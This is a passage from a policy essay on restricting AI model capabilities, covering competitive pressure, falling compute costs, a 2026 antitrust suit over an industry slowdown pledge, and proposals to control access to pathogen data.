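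Grace gives other ways in which limits help people trust each other. A promise is more convincing from someone who finds it hard to break promises. People can often tell what others are feeling from their faces, because most people can't fully control their expressions. They also expect a friend who has been kind for five years to stay kind, since few people can switch to an entirely different character. People have less evidence for judging whether to trust an AI system that can lie smoothly or change its personality at will.

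If the invoice company is confident that its system can't write programs, it might let the system enter routine invoices without a person checking each one. A slightly less accurate system could then save more work than a better one that needs constant supervision.

Grace applies the argument only to dealings with other agents, and knows of no case in which a creature alone in the universe would be better off with less ability. The other agents also have to believe that the ability is missing. A customer can't see which abilities a model lacks, so needs evidence from someone who has tried to restore them.

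### Competition and falling prices

If only one developer restricts its public model, it may lose users to competitors that don't. The developer then earns less, and the restriction protects fewer people because it no longer applies to those users' requests. The developer can keep some of them by giving vetted professionals access to the model's full capabilities, or by selling to companies that value a limited system.

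Even if the developer keeps its customers, the ability it withholds may soon become cheap elsewhere. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

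At that rate, an attack that costs $10,000 in computing today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two. Prices fall faster at first, about 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that prices fall 24.5-fold a year for one mathematics test and 3.23-fold for another.

These figures come from tests of mathematics, science and games, so they may not apply to hacking or biology. They also cover only abilities that are already on sale. If every leading developer withheld an ability, it might have no market price to fall, but open models would probably have it before long. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best models that run on a home computer's graphics chip are a year or less behind the most advanced ones on several general measures.

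#### What a delay is worth

In the worked example, suppose that 60% of the thwarted attackers succeed with another system in the first year and 90% do in the second, as rivals catch up. The restriction gains $5 million in the first year and loses $4 million in the second, for a net gain of $1 million. If rivals catch up after six months instead, the net loss over the two years is $3.5 million.

A delay is worth more if defenders use it. Anthropic's early release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, for example, gave them time to repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. If repairs in the example's first year prevent ten further break-ins in the second, the restriction is worth another $5 million. In biology, governments might use the time to improve disease monitoring or screen orders for synthetic DNA. If nobody prepares, a delay mostly postpones the harm, although a year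 without an attack is still valuable.

Falling prices matter much less when the concern is harm caused by the company's own system, because that harm doesn't depend on what other models can do.

### Agreeing to hold back together

If all the main developers withheld the same ability, none would lose customers to the others by doing so. But an agreement between competitors to offer a worse product may break antitrust law.

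On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow AI development together and improve safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four the following week. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

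The subscribers' complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The employees meant this as a reason for governments to act, but the subscribers present it as an early sign of coordination. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own, and they accept that companies may ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

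These are allegations, and they concern the pace of development rather than one particular ability. But an agreement to withhold hacking skill could face a similar objection, since subscribers would get less for their money. If the subscribers are right about the law, a developer can restrict its own systems, despite competitive pressure not to, but cannot legally make the agreement that would remove that pressure.

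Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies didn't need to wait for a waiver before beginning. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

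### Rules that would require restriction

A legal requirement to restrict models could remove the disadvantage a developer faces when it restricts alone, without rivals having to reach an agreement. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce biological risks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that the code of practice on how to do this is voluntary, and that developers have considerable discretion in how they evaluate and report the risks. This makes it hard for regulators to compare one company's safeguards with another's.

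*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a US bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The bill would apply to particular models instead of setting a general rule about which abilities developers must leave out.

#### Controlling pathogen data

The most detailed proposal for biology would control the data that models learn from. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) sort biological data into five levels by how much each kind might help a model design a dangerous pathogen.

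| Level | Examples of data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs of who uses it |
| 2 | How animal viruses move between species | Only for researchers with verified credentials |
| 3 | What helps human viruses spread, cause disease or evade immunity | Approval for each use |
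| 4 | Virus variants shown to be more dangerous than natural ones | Screening before access |

For the top two levels, researchers would send their programs to a secure computing centre instead of downloading the data. The centre would run the programs and check the results before releasing them. It could also refuse to release the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data.

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. The board's rules would cover everyone, while many earlier US rules on risky research apply only to scientists with government funding. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal. Congress would also pay to build secure computing centres so that small laboratories could comply.

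These controls could keep data filtering effective for longer, because attackers would find it harder to retrain a filtered model without suitable data. But the proposal covers only newly created data, not the viral sequences already in public databases. It also assumes that the most dangerous abilities require laboratory measurements of what viruses do. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict how well viruses reproduce from genetic sequences alone, and that the levels would need to be revised if such models became good enough.

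#### Supporters and critics

More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the researchers endorsed controls in general, and the five-level framework came later as a way to design them. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) instead describes the researchers as supporting the framework itself. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, asks governments and research funders to impose narrow restrictions and review them regularly.

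NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes controlling access to the finished tools instead. Developers would check who users are and whether they have a legitimate purpose, with stricter checks for riskier tools. These checks keep the ability available to vetted scientists, but they give little protection once someone has downloaded a tool's weights.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia post mostly favourable to the proposed controls, argues that the proposed access levels might have restricted many of the early studies of how the virus enters cells just when scientists most needed them. Scientists published the first genome of the virus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine makers were using it and those studies before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The proposal would lift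 restrictions during a major outbreak, but officials would have had to recognise the emergency before anyone knew how serious it was. An exception that begins automatically when a new virus infects people would avoid some of that delay, but it would also release sensitive data sooner.

The Trump administration's priorities may be a larger obstacle. Its Genesis Mission aims to train AI on huge scientific datasets to speed up discovery. Bloomfield and colleagues' plan needn't conflict with this, because almost all biological data would stay open, but it would be hard to persuade an administration that wants AI research to move quickly to accept a new board with power over data. Bloomfield and colleagues also expect their plan to work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.
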